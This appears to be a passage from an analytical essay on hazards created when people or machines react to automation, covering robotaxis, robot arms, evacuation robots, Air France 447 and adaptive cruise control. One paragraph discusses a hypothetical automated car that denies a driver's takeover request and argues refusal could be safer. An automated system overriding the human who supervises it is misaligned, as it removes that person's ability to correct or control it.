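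Pedestrians can also misread a working light. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might correctly signal that it is yielding to someone further down the road, and a nearer pedestrian might think the signal is meant for them.

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports a more reassuring result from a smaller experiment. Eighteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets each faced a car 12 times. A green figure on the car's front meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it wouldn't. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong the ninth time, and none of them crossed on that occasion.

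Only about half of the nine people saw the dangerous error, a green figure on a car that kept going, so that result is weak evidence that people checked the car as well as the display. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, an error that could only make them wait unnecessarily. If the true chance of stepping out was the same as in Leeds, about 36%, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that all four or five people stayed on the pavement. The car was also slower, appearing 39 m away at 30 km/h, which gave people 4.7 seconds to see what it was doing.

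The participants' answers afterwards are less reassuring. Seven of the nine hesitated during the faulty trial, and their trust fell but recovered by the next one, which Holländer and colleagues see as a possible sign of overtrust. Only two of the 18 said that the car had not behaved as they expected.

*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* describes the danger of overtrust as relying on the display and paying too little attention to how the car is moving. People could also neglect other traffic, even if the display were perfectly reliable. Neither experiment can show whether they do, because the street in Leeds had one lane and one car, and Holländer's street had no other moving traffic. A direct test would put a second car in the next lane, have the first signal truthfully that it was yielding, and record whether people looked for the second car before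 walking past the first.

### Adjusting correctly or too far

Another explanation for all of this is that people are adjusting sensibly to a safer vehicle. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will yield, or may have come to sense that a car that brakes reliably needs less room. For safety, the motive matters less than whether people have judged the car correctly. A pedestrian who steps out because a robotaxi has ample room to stop and will certainly do so is exploiting the car, but has judged it correctly.

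Drivers who leave a shorter gap when cutting in ahead of a Waymo may well be right that it is safe for the two cars involved. At 51.7 km/h, the median speed of the cars cutting in, a vehicle covers 2 m in 0.14 seconds. If the Waymo starts braking at least that much sooner than a human driver would, the shorter gap doesn't reduce the usual safety margin. But the driver behind the Waymo reacts no faster than before, and drivers cutting in probably haven't taken that driver into account.

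The pedestrians in Leeds look more like people who trusted the signal too much. Before the first false signal, they had seen the light signal correctly 18 times. At 95% confidence, 18 correct signals in a row are still compatible with a signal that is wrong 15% of the time, far above the one in 1,000 at which stepping out stops being worthwhile in the crossing game. In the pedestrians' defence, the researchers had told them what the light meant, and the cars were virtual and couldn't hurt them.

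Evidence that people become careful again when the danger returns would favour the rival reading. A driver who understands why a Waymo needs less room should leave more when the road is wet or another vehicle is close behind the Waymo, whereas a driver who has only learned that Waymos give way would cut in just as closely. The recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues used could provide a rough test if they include enough cut-ins with a vehicle close behind the Waymo.

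A field experiment could control for the extra space that automated cars leave by having one trained driver drive the same car in the same way, with visible sensors on some days and without them on others. If people cut in closer only when they see the sensors, they are reacting to what they believe about the car. If the gaps don't change, the extra space probably explains why people cut in closer to automated cars.

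The most worrying result would be people taking more risks around human drivers too. Researchers could check for this by measuring the gaps people accept when they cross or cut in, before robotaxis arrive in a city and again a few years later. Accepting shorter gaps only in front of robotaxis might be a reasonable adjustment, but if people also did so in front of human drivers, the habit would have spread to cars that had not become any safer. Researchers would need a comparison city without robotaxis, because driving habits change for other reasons.

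Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should want automated cars to be a little less predictable, so that people exploit them less. This works badly in the crossing game. Waiting would become a pedestrian's best choice again only if the car failed to stop for more than one in 1,000 of the people who stepped out, and no company could defend that. Bluffing, for example by slowing later than necessary, would work only until people learned that the car always stopped, and would leave less room for error in the meantime.

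It seems better to reduce what people gain by forcing the car to stop. If a robotaxi slows early for someone waiting at the kerb, the wait is so short that they have little reason to step out in front of it. More broadly, Millard-Ball describes how city planners could either put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws to keep traffic moving, or give more of the street to pedestrians. Giving pedestrians more of the street also helps with human drivers if it lowers speeds. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in just over 9 m. The driver in the next lane who first saw the pedestrian from 20 m away would therefore stop with more than 10 m to spare.

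## People startled, misled or provoked by robots

Drivers and pedestrians who meet robotaxis every day gradually learn what the cars will do, but someone who works beside a robot arm for the first time, or follows a guide robot out of a smoky building, has had no such practice.

### Flinching from a robot arm

Suppose a worker is fitting a part at a bench when the robot arm opposite suddenly moves. The movement would be harmless if she kept still, because the arm will stop well short of her, but she jerks back and puts her elbow in the path of a second arm.

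Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, measured whether a robot arm's movements startled people, a reaction that could lead them to act dangerously. One at a time, 29 people sat at a table and answered a quiz on a tablet while the arm moved nearby. At intervals the arm reached towards the person and stopped at distances ranging from 25 cm from the tablet to the tablet's edge, which was about 4 cm from the person's fingertips. It moved at 0.25 m/s in one set of approaches and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two people then checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise.

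Participants reacted most often the first time the arm approached, when nobody expected it. The researchers left those first approaches out of their model because participants knew about all the later ones. That is sensible for a worker who spends every shift beside the same arm, but the model probably underestimates how often a visitor or new employee will react.

The researchers also defined a reaction broadly. They counted raised eyebrows and rapid blinking, which don't move a person toward another machine, as well as jerking shoulders and leaning away. They also counted freezing, which involves no movement but can leave a person in the arm's way. A reaction rate of 15% therefore doesn't mean that 15% of approaches produce a dangerous movement.

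Kirschner and colleagues used the results to build a speed limiter. An engineer chooses an acceptable reaction rate, and the software converts it into a maximum speed for each distance from the person. The arm stays within the lower of that speed and a separate limit based on data about collision injuries. The team set the acceptable rate at 15% and tried the limiter on 11 new people.

| Distance from the tablet | Speed limit | Reactions, coder 1 | Reactions, coder 2 |
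|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

The paper reports success at five of the six distances, but coder 1's count supports only four, because the 19% reaction rate at 5 cm is above the limit. The coders differed by a single reaction at 5 cm, which implies only about 21 approaches at that distance. Four reactions in 21 approaches gives a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 42%. No comparison group met the arm at full speed, so the test doesn't show how much the slowing helped.

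The arm was barely moving at the tablet's edge, yet people still reacted at least a quarter of the time. Stopping further away would probably work better there, and would also be quicker. An arm that keeps to these limits takes about 1.7 seconds to cover the last 25 cm, including 1.2 seconds for the final 10 cm. At 1 m/s, it would cover the same 25 cm in a quarter of a second.

The drawback of a robot arm stopping further away is that the worker has to reach. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, ten people took objects from a robot arm at five distances, and all had to lean forward at the furthest. Five flinched as the arm came to the nearest position, and three as it came to the next nearest. Yet none showed signs of fear or discomfort, and half showed joy when they first used the arm. An employer who only asked workers whether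 they felt comfortable could miss the flinching.

A robot's unexplained pause has a milder effect, but it can still distract people. In the assembly experiments reported in *Gaze detection as a social cue to initiate natural human-robot collaboration*, a software problem sometimes delayed the robot by a few seconds, and participants looked up to see what was happening. Looking up is harmless at a table but riskier for someone guiding a heavy part with both hands.

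None of these experiments linked reactions to injury records. They show that people flinch, freeze and look up, but not how often a worker then drops a load or backs into another machine, or how often anyone gets hurt.

The most useful result for safety standards is that slow movement does not prevent reactions. Kirschner and colleagues describe 0.25 m/s as a general safety limit for teaching a collaborative robot its movements, and the arm in their test was moving more slowly than that at the three closest distances. An assessor applying ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, or ISO 13482, for personal care robots, therefore shouldn't take a low speed as proof that nobody will flinch. Showing that a collision would be too gentle to injure anyone isn't enough either, because a worker who flinches could be hurt without the arm touching her.

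Startle can also affect someone's health directly. On the evening of 5 March 2026 in Macau, a woman in her seventies was using her phone when she suddenly noticed a humanoid robot behind her. Police said the robot had not touched her and she had no injuries, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment, CBS News reported. A video shows her shouting at the robot while it waves its arms. Lusa's *Macau* (2026) reported that an employee was operating the robot to advertise a tutoring centre, so the case is weak evidence about autonomous behaviour. It does suggest that a robot should approach people from where they can see it.

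### Following a robot the wrong way

In an emergency, people may trust a robot too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people each follow a guide robot in an ordinary task. Half of them saw it navigate badly. Minutes later, the researchers simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and all 26 people chose to follow the robot's directions.

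The team then tested other kinds of failure on a few more people. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Of the 42 participants in Robinette's totals, which R&D World published, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left through the marked emergency exit. All 26 people in the original experiment had followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the extra tests did.

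Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot go wrong. Even if a fifth of people would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. So the result is strong evidence only against the idea that seeing one bad performance makes most people wary.

When 37 of 42 people follow a robot's wrong directions, following them seems to be the ordinary response, and the hazard is close to a direct one. It looks secondary by the test of ordinary competence, since anyone could have left through the door they came in by, but a designer should assume that people will go where the robot sends them.

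### Why the robot's mistakes did not make people cautious

The researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where some of them worked. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may also hand over responsibility for the decision. A simpler reason is that the earlier mistake had few consequences for them, while smoke left them little time to look for another way out.

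The participants may also have been playing along. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' own suggestions that people may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. If people were being polite, they should be more careful in a real fire, but if danger made them depend on the robot, a real fire would make them rely on it more.

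A later virtual experiment helps somewhat in choosing between them. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes how remote participants followed a robot to a meeting room. For some participants, the robot made mistakes on the way. When an emergency began, the robot either led them to an exit on the right or pointed them towards the next robot along the route. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The table shows the share who followed the robot.

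| | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12% | 3% |

Participants had evidently noticed the mistake. When the robot led the way, a mistake reduced the share of participants who followed it by 15 percentage points if there was no crowd and by at least 33 if there was one. So people seem to act on their doubts mainly when they have someone else to follow. In the 2016 experiment, each participant faced the robot alone.

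That doesn't explain the whole difference between the two experiments. The physical robot gave directions by pointing, and all 13 people followed it after seeing it go wrong. In the closest virtual equivalent, with an earlier mistake and no crowd, only 19% of participants followed the robot. Smoke and a real alarm may have made people more dependent on the physical robot. Someone at home on a screen also feels less pressure to be polite or to finish the experiment properly.

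Wagner, who worked on both experiments, acknowledges that his laboratory had "mixed results" when it used physical experiments to check its simulations. In 2021 he knew of only one test of a physical robot in an evacuation experiment outside his own group, in which the robot led about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. That test did not repeat the 2016 design, so it neither confirms nor refutes the finding that people follow a robot they have seen go wrong. More such tests would be hard to run. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that people who know they are in an experiment are hard to convince that an emergency is real. Wagner's group has since turned to virtual reality as a compromise.

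People's willingness to follow robots also makes guide robots useful. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look and act authoritative so that people will leave. But people would follow an authoritative robot just as readily to an exit that had been closed since the robot received its map. Under Wagner's first principle, a building is better off with no evacuation robot than with one that may add to the danger.

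Having the robot explain its directions would not necessarily help, because a robot that was wrong about an exit could give an equally persuasive explanation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which the robot's directions differed from a crowd's movement, and found that people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions.

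According to the paper on the 2016 experiment, only seeing the robot make errors during the emergency itself persuaded participants not to follow it, and some followed it even then. A robot that detects that it is lost should therefore make the failure obvious at once by lowering its arms, switching off its direction signs and playing a message that tells people to use the marked exits.

### Children who block a robot

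Children sometimes treat a robot much as some drivers treat a cautious car. Researchers working with a social robot (one built to interact with people) in a shopping mall hallway found that children repeatedly blocked its path. Some swore at it, and a few kicked and punched it.

Kicking a robot is clearly abuse, but blocking it is a borderline case, like pulling out in front of a car known to brake. If a child ran backwards to stay in front of the robot and collided with someone carrying hot coffee, the robot's cautious behaviour would have contributed to the accident.

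Because a robot has difficulty talking children out of obstructing or abusing it, Brščić and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, used a planner that predicted when this was likely and tried to move the robot closer to nearby adults before the trouble started. As a hypothetical example, if the planner put the chance of being blocked in the next minute at 30% in an empty corridor and 5% beside a group of parents, the robot would go past the parents even if that route were longer.

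A planner that makes the robot move away from children doesn't depend on them following instructions, but it takes the robot into busier parts of the mall, where an adult could trip over it. Children may also enjoy chasing a robot that runs away. A mall would need to count falls and near misses as well as obstructions to know whether the planner made people safer. It is well established that children block robots, but that alone is not evidence that anyone gets hurt.

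### Movement that shows where a robot is going

A robot could avoid some unwanted reactions by making its next move obvious. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents a way to do this through movement alone. Motion is legible if someone who sees only the beginning can quickly and correctly infer the goal, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

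Making a robot's movement predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two bottles standing close together. A straight reach is predictable, but its first half looks much like a reach for the bottle on the right. If the arm curves out to the left, a person watching can tell sooner which bottle it is going for, although someone who already knew would find the curve odd.

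Dragan and Srinivasa measure legibility by averaging, over the whole movement, the probability that an observer would assign to the correct goal, with more weight on early moments. For example, a reach could be divided into four equal parts with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the observer's probability for the left bottle during a straight reach is 50%, 60%, 80% and then 100%, the score is (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) ÷ 10, or 0.64. If the curved reach gives 70%, 90%, 100% and 100%, the score is 0.85.

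An algorithm that only maximised this score might exaggerate the curve without limit, so the researchers restricted how far the path could depart from what people expect. In tests with novice users, exaggeration within that limit made the motion more legible. Exaggeration beyond it confused users and made them much less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

In a later thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested legible and predictable motion in a task that people did with a physical robot. The results suggested that such motion improved task performance and increased people's trust and comfort. However, the sheltered workshop trial showed that people can flinch even at a robot they seem comfortable with.

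The curve could also startle someone, because an arm that swings left to signal the left bottle comes closer to anyone standing on that side. Under Kirschner's limits, an arm that passes 10 cm nearer to a person must move 0.15 m/s slower, which would lose some of the time the clearer signal saved. Where possible, the arm should exaggerate its motion in a direction where nobody is standing.

Legible motion helps only if the robot's goal is a good one and the observer means well. People will still go the wrong way if a guide robot clearly points them to a dark room. A child who wants to block a robot can get in front of it sooner if its motion shows early where it is heading.

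## Operators who react wrongly when automation surprises them

Unlike a passer-by who flinches at a robot, pilots train for years to take over from automation, and aircraft designers rely on them to do it correctly. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France jet switched itself off over the Atlantic. The jet could still fly, but its pilots stalled it within about a minute, and all 228 people on board died.

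The autopilot on this Airbus A330 was conventional automation that held the height and heading the crew had selected. It didn't make the kinds of decisions a robotaxi makes. The case is worth studying closely because its records are more detailed than public reports of robotaxi crashes, which don't give a braking rate. The flight recorders preserved 1,300 measurements and two hours of cockpit sound, so investigators could trace the pilots' reaction second by second.

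### How Air France 447 stalled

France's air-accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain was resting, and the less experienced of the two copilots in the cockpit was flying.

An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow and sense its pressure. Ice crystals probably clogged the probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers compare three speed measurements and reject them when they disagree too much. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual stall protection.

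An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. Lowering the nose reduces the angle.

The engines and controls still worked. This kind of icing usually clears within a minute or two, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The written procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic aids, set the nose angle and thrust from a table, and fly level while working out which measurements were wrong. The pilots did have to act, because the aircraft was rolling to the right and the automation had just reduced thrust below what level flight needed. But small corrections to the roll and some extra thrust would have been enough.

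| Time after disconnection | Aircraft and instruments | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Aircraft begins to roll right | Flying pilot takes over, steers left and raises the nose |
| 5 s | Stall warning sounds briefly | Other pilot asks what it is |
| 11 s | Nose is rising towards 11° | Other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | Left speed display recovers, showing 223 knots | Flying pilot has lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continues |
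| 46 s | Stall warning begins to sound continuously | Flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose again |
| Just over 1 min | Climb peaks at about 38,000 feet | Flying pilot keeps the nose up |
| 1 min 37 s | Aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute; warning stops within seconds | Captain returns |
| About 2 min 10 s | Warning starts again | Flying pilot lowers the nose |
| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16° up | |

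The climb took away speed that the aircraft needed to stay in the air. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, an A330 flies at about 237 m/s. If thrust only balances drag, climbing 3,000 feet (914 m) slows it to √(237² − 2 × 9.8 × 914), or about 196 m/s. Lift varies with the square of speed, so at the same angle of attack the wings would produce about 32% less lift, and the thinner air would reduce it further. To make up for this, the angle of attack has to increase, and in cruise it is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

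The flying pilot may have first pulled the nose up to correct a descent that was partly an instrument error. The iced probes had also disrupted the altitude calculation, so the altitude on his display dropped by about 330 feet. The nose had dipped slightly in the turbulence. A gentle pull would have been a reasonable response to both, but he pulled abruptly and far too hard for that altitude.

### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

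The A330's computers ignore the angle of attack when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading. This prevents false alarms, but as the aircraft fell with its nose high, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped, even though the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees.

When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the stall warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped. Someone judging by the alarm alone would have thought that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising the nose ended it.

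This misleading pattern doesn't explain how the crew got into the stall. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before this pattern began, and BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain came back. The same logic may have done more harm earlier, when it cut short the first warning just after the autopilot disconnected. Such a brief warning is easy to dismiss as false.

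The crew had several other cues to interpret besides the long warning. A different alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning began, so they may not have picked out the new sound. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show where to point the nose, had disappeared and then come back, indicating a slight climb. The flying pilot also seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. A message on the central screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and he could have mistaken the shaking of the stall for the effects of excessive speed. Raising the nose is a reasonable response to excessive speed, but it worsens a stall.

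The BEA suggested that keeping the stall warning active at all times might help when ice or other particles disrupt the speed measurements. This would cause more false alarms, and crews already tended to distrust the warning. The flight director is a better candidate for an easy fix, because a pilot loses little if its bars stay off until someone deliberately switches them back on.

### Noticing, understanding and choosing

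An operator who takes over from automation has to notice that something has changed, work out what the machine is doing, and choose an action. The pilots of Air France 447 partly failed at all three.

The crew noticed the autopilot disconnecting because it set off a loud alarm and a light, whereas the speed display changed silently. They took manual control, as they had been trained to do.

The problem was harder to understand because the aircraft's computers had detected the conflicting speeds but displayed only the consequences. The other pilot read out that automatic thrust had gone and that the controls had changed mode, but there was no message about the unreliable speed measurements. He still recognised the loss of speed information after 11 seconds, but neither copilot connected it with the procedure.

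The flying pilot had to act before either pilot understood the problem. BEA attributes his excessive first pull on the stick to the "startle effect" and emotional shock. A startle reflex could explain a jerk when the alarm sounded, but not why he was still raising the nose a minute later. Surprise explains that better, though BEA could offer only possible reasons. One is that he had already wanted to climb above the clouds when the autopilot disconnected, and carried on with that plan without quite deciding to.

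Chen and colleagues' simulator experiment only partly supports this account, because it linked slower processing of spoken numbers to startle but not to surprise. The finding may help explain how a crew can fail to take in a spoken stall warning, but a listening task doesn't measure how hard a surprised pilot pulls on the stick.

BEA studied earlier cases on the A330 and the similar A340 in which crews lost their speed displays in cruise, and these are a better comparison. Almost all the crews who heard the stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. As far as BEA could tell, none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Yet none of these known events led to a significant departure from the flight path.

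Distrusting the warning and overlooking the procedure were therefore ordinary reactions, but holding the nose up until the aircraft stalled was not. An ordinary crew could probably have kept the aircraft in the air, so the hazard was secondary by the test of ordinary competence. But the ordinary crews had also missed two of the defences meant to protect them, and were safe mainly because they didn't make a large wrong input.

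### The dispute over human error

Airbus blamed the crash on erratic behaviour and poor decisions by the crew, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). There is a serious case for this view. The procedure was technically adequate. All three pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the previous training season, and Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight. Pilots also learn to lower the nose in a stall in their first few hours of training.

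Before the accident, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities knew that ice could clog the probes, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no known event had taken an aircraft far off its path. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the European safety agency had confirmed how severe the failure was but decided not to make new probes compulsory. Airbus and Air France began modifying aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

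The earlier flights were weaker evidence than they seemed, because none of the crews had used the procedure, so it cannot have kept those aircraft safe. A small number of safe outcomes also cannot rule out a substantial risk. If, for example, 30 crews had met the failure and all had landed safely, the true chance of losing the aircraft could still have been almost one in ten, at 95% confidence. The companies would have learned more from examining what the crews did.

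The training also differed from the real event in important ways. In the simulator, the airspeed readings disagreed, but trainees didn't face the many messages that appeared in the real event. Stall exercises took place at around 10,000 feet, where there is much more margin, and trainees knew that the warning was coming. The pilot flying Air France 447 may have remembered the stall-warning procedure for take-off, since he used full thrust and a nose angle of about 12 degrees, close to the procedure's 12.5 degrees. At 38,000 feet, the engines don't have enough power for that to work.

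BEA's investigators asked whether another crew would have reacted the same way in the same situation. Calling the accident "human error" describes what went wrong on one flight but doesn't settle that question. Better selection or coaching might be enough if only this crew would have stalled the aircraft, but if many crews would misread the same displays, replacing the pilots would leave the hazard in place.

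The A330's designers had assumed that pilots would recognise an approaching stall within a few seconds and remember what to do, although most pilots encounter one only a few times in a career. The aircraft's safety depended on that assumption as much as on its probes, so the assumption needed testing too. Engineers tested probes in wind tunnels, but BEA found no defined method for verifying that a training programme was adequate.

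A simulator test can't reproduce every combination of failure messages, and a pilot who expects the failure isn't surprised by it. But instructors could simulate an airspeed indicator failure without warning during a session that crews believe is about something else. Comparing these crews' altitude errors with those of crews who expected the failure would show how much surprise adds to the errors.

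French courts have disagreed about whether failings by Air France and Airbus caused the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies, finding negligence but no certain causal link (Estado de Minas, *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio*, 2025). Prosecutors had asked for that acquittal, but they changed their minds on appeal and requested convictions in November 2025 (Bir, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, 2026).

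On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held Airbus at fault for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform crews properly, and Air France for inadequate training and information. AFP reported that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

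The appeal court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". BEA, which doesn't assign blame, listed the pilots' control inputs among the causes. These findings are compatible if the court meant legal responsibility, because a company can be guilty of leaving a crew unprepared even when a pilot's inputs stalled the aircraft. For preventing another crash, the court's account of the causal chain is more useful than its finding of sole responsibility, because engineers can improve the probes, displays and training as well as the pilot's response.

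A second Paris judgment shows that checking whether training took place is much easier than checking whether it worked. On 28 September 2026 a criminal court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). The crash killed 116 people. Evidence at the trial suggested that the crew had left the anti-icing system off and that ice on pressure sensors led the automation to reduce engine power. The crew did not react properly before the aircraft stalled, according to Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d’Air Algérie*.

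The court rejected some of the prosecution's arguments about poor training. But HotNews' *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă*, citing Reuters, reports that it found the captain had not had a proper skills check and the crew had flown too few refresher flights after a period of inactivity. The judgment is not final, and Swiftair maintains that its training met the standards in force. An airline can find a missed check in its records, but Air France could not have told from its records how the pilots of Flight 447, who had completed their unreliable-airspeed exercise, would react to a real failure.

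### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers have far less training than pilots, but their first reaction can be much easier. In the unexpected-braking complaints about Tesla cars, drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. They could see an empty road ahead and cancel the braking with a familiar pedal, without having to work out why the car was slowing.

Drivers can respond wrongly to unexpected steering in more ways, because they have to judge the size of the correction as well as its direction. Suppose a lane-centring function starts to move a car left at 0.5 m/s. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.9 m, which leaves 0.8 m on each side. After one second, the driver steers right hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at 3 m/s².

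That correction stops the drift in 0.17 seconds. If the startled driver holds it for 0.7 seconds, the car is almost back in the middle of the lane but moving right at 1.6 m/s, more than three times as fast as the original drift. It will cross the right-hand line in about 0.6 seconds unless the driver steers back. The driver's reaction would then endanger anyone in the next lane on the right, although the car had first drifted away from them. Without any correction, the function's error would have taken 1.6 seconds to carry the car over the left-hand line.

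The calculation leaves out how tyres and steering respond, and it can't show how often drivers over-correct. A test-track experiment could measure how often they do by having the function steer a car slightly off course, with only some of the drivers warned beforehand. The useful measure would be how far drivers in each group crossed the opposite line, since an average reaction time would miss a response that was fast but too strong.

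Car designers also tend to depend on the driver. In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) argues that automation challenges the idea that hazards can be reduced primarily through human control. Engineers therefore need to re-examine controllability, the rating of how well people can avoid harm by reacting in time, when a person and a machine share the driving. Monkhouse discusses methods of analysis and does not measure how drivers behave.

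Monkhouse also describes how early road-safety researchers spent decades trying to identify and punish the "accident-prone driver". In the Israeli figures she cites, 82.6% of drivers who had accidents between 1983 and 2004 had only one, and fewer than 5% had three or more. Drivers with a single accident therefore accounted for about two thirds of all the accidents. Most accidents would still have happened if the drivers with repeat accidents had been taken off the road. Similarly, replacing one flight crew would not have changed the A330's displays.

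Giving drivers more time helps, but understanding the situation can take longer than taking the wheel. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, a driver normally gets at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car begins to stop itself. The crew of Air France 447 recognised a speed problem after 11 seconds and still hadn't found the right procedure after 46 seconds. Drivers have a simpler task than the crew did if they can see the road and know which way to steer, but this advantage may be smaller at night, in spray, or when the car hands over because its sensors have lost the lane.

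The opposite problem arises when a driver wants control and the car does not hand it over. In *AV-PsySafe*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues describe a hypothetical automated car that swerves from side to side during a motorway lane change. The alarmed driver asks to take over, but the car denies the request and displays a message about a braking fault that is too generic to understand in the time available. *AV-PsySafe* uses the case to illustrate a method for assessing psychological harm and leaves takeover performance to other studies.

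Refusing could be the safer choice if the car still has the manoeuvre under control and a startled driver would probably over-correct. But Sirgabsou and colleagues note that even completely safe behaviour can look like a threat if it is unusual and the vehicle doesn't communicate its intention well. A driver who believes the car is about to crash may grab the wheel or stamp on the brake regardless of the message. The designers would have to decide in advance whether those inputs should override the automation. An override lets the driver stop a crash that the car is about to cause, but it also lets the driver cause one that the car was about to avoid.

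## Machines reacting to other machines

A machine can create a secondary hazard when it reacts to another machine, even though it can't be startled. A response that makes sense for one machine can do harm when each machine in a long line responds to the one in front.

The best-tested example is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which measures the distance and speed of the car ahead and adjusts its own car's speed to keep a set gap. Drivers choose the gap in seconds, so the distance in metres grows with speed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) explains that research in the mid-1990s ruled out a gap fixed in metres because a line of cars keeping such a gap could not be stable.

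### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose the driver at the head of a line of ACC cars slows briefly. If the first follower responds late, it ends up too close and has to drop below the leader's speed to get its gap back. The car behind it then faces a larger drop in speed, also responds late, and slows down even more.

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance doesn't grow as it passes down the line. To check this, engineers treat any disturbance as a mixture of regular swings in speed, each with its own frequency. The gain at a given frequency is the size of the swing in a car's speed divided by the size of the swing in the speed of the car ahead. String stability requires a gain of at most 1 at every frequency. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) applies the same limit to the gain from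 the first car in a line to the last.

Each car passes its change in speed on to the next, so the gains multiply. With a gain of 1.2 per car, a 2 m/s drop in speed grows to 2 × 1.2⁵, or about 5 m/s, at the fifth follower.

| Gain of each car | Dip at 1st follower | Dip at 5th follower | Dip at 10th follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.0 | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
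| 1.2 | 2.4 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 12.4 m/s |

Low gain at other frequencies doesn't offset a gain of 1.2 at one frequency, because in a long enough line the part of the disturbance at that frequency outgrows the rest.

### Road tests of production cars

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each followed a lead car that held steady speeds between 35 and 75 mph, alternated between 55 mph and a slightly lower speed, and briefly slowed by 6 to 20 mph. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a mathematical model to each car. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

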